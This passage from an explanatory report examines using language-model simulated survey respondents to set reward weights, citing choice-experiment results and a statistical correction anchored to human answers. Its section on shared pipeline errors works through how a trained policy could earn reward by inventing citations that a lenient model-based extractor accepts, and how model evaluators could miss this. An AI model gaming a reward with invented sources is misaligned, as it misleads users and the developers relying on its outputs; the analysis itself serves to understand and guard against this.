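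These savings are less impressive than they sound. In the first case, 50 human answers gave estimates as accurate as about 250 would have without simulation, and in the second, 200 were as good as about 270. A thousand simulated answers therefore made the estimates roughly as accurate as 50 or so real respondents would. Simulation would probably have added little to a survey as large as the one on women's health chatbots, but it could add more where human answers are scarce, as in a small subgroup.

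In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a large choice experiment on delivery options for online shopping. Uncorrected answers from a language model gave slightly worse part-worths than a tenth of the human data did, while corrected answers lowered the error by about 17 percentage points. Without information about individual customers, the model matched their choices among five options only 42.8% of the time. Showing it seven of a customer's earlier choices raised this to 52.4%.

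They also used the method to extend a field experiment in which a new delivery feature had reduced the share of same-day orders by 0.60 percentage points. A correction based on a tenth of the regions estimated a drop of 0.65 points in the others. But a correction based only on the first day's human data estimated a drop of 0.24 points, which was far too small despite its narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.26. This is discouraging for efforts to keep an old survey current with simulated respondents, because they also require a correction to hold over time.

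### When the whole pipeline shares an error

A language model that answers the survey from attribute tables alone has one advantage over people, because a year of using the assistant cannot change its answers. But those answers come from its training, so a developer who uses them as survey data no longer has an outside source for the weights. If the extractor and the policy are also language models, all three may make the same errors.

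Shared errors can multiply, because the reward for a fake attribute is its weight times the chance that the extractor accepts it. Suppose the correct weight for a source is 0.5 and a careful extractor accepts 20% of invented sources. Inventing a source then earns 0.1 on average. If simulated respondents double the weight, it earns 0.2. If instead a lenient extractor accepts 80% of invented sources, it earns 0.4. With both errors, it earns 0.8. A policy from the same model family may already be good at writing citations that such an extractor accepts.

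Shared errors are also hard to notice. If a developer asked simulated respondents whether the trained policy's answers were better than the starting model's, the respondents would approve of the same impressive citations that misled the extractor. Using models from different companies helps only where their mistakes differ. In the study by Brand and colleagues, models from more than one company shared the mistaken preference for smaller laptop screens, and retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on human answers did not correct it.

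With the statistical correction, the human answers again determine what the weights should be, and the simulated answers mainly reduce noise. The reward is then anchored to the human sample, however small, so the people in it still need to be representative, recently surveyed and unfamiliar with the policy.
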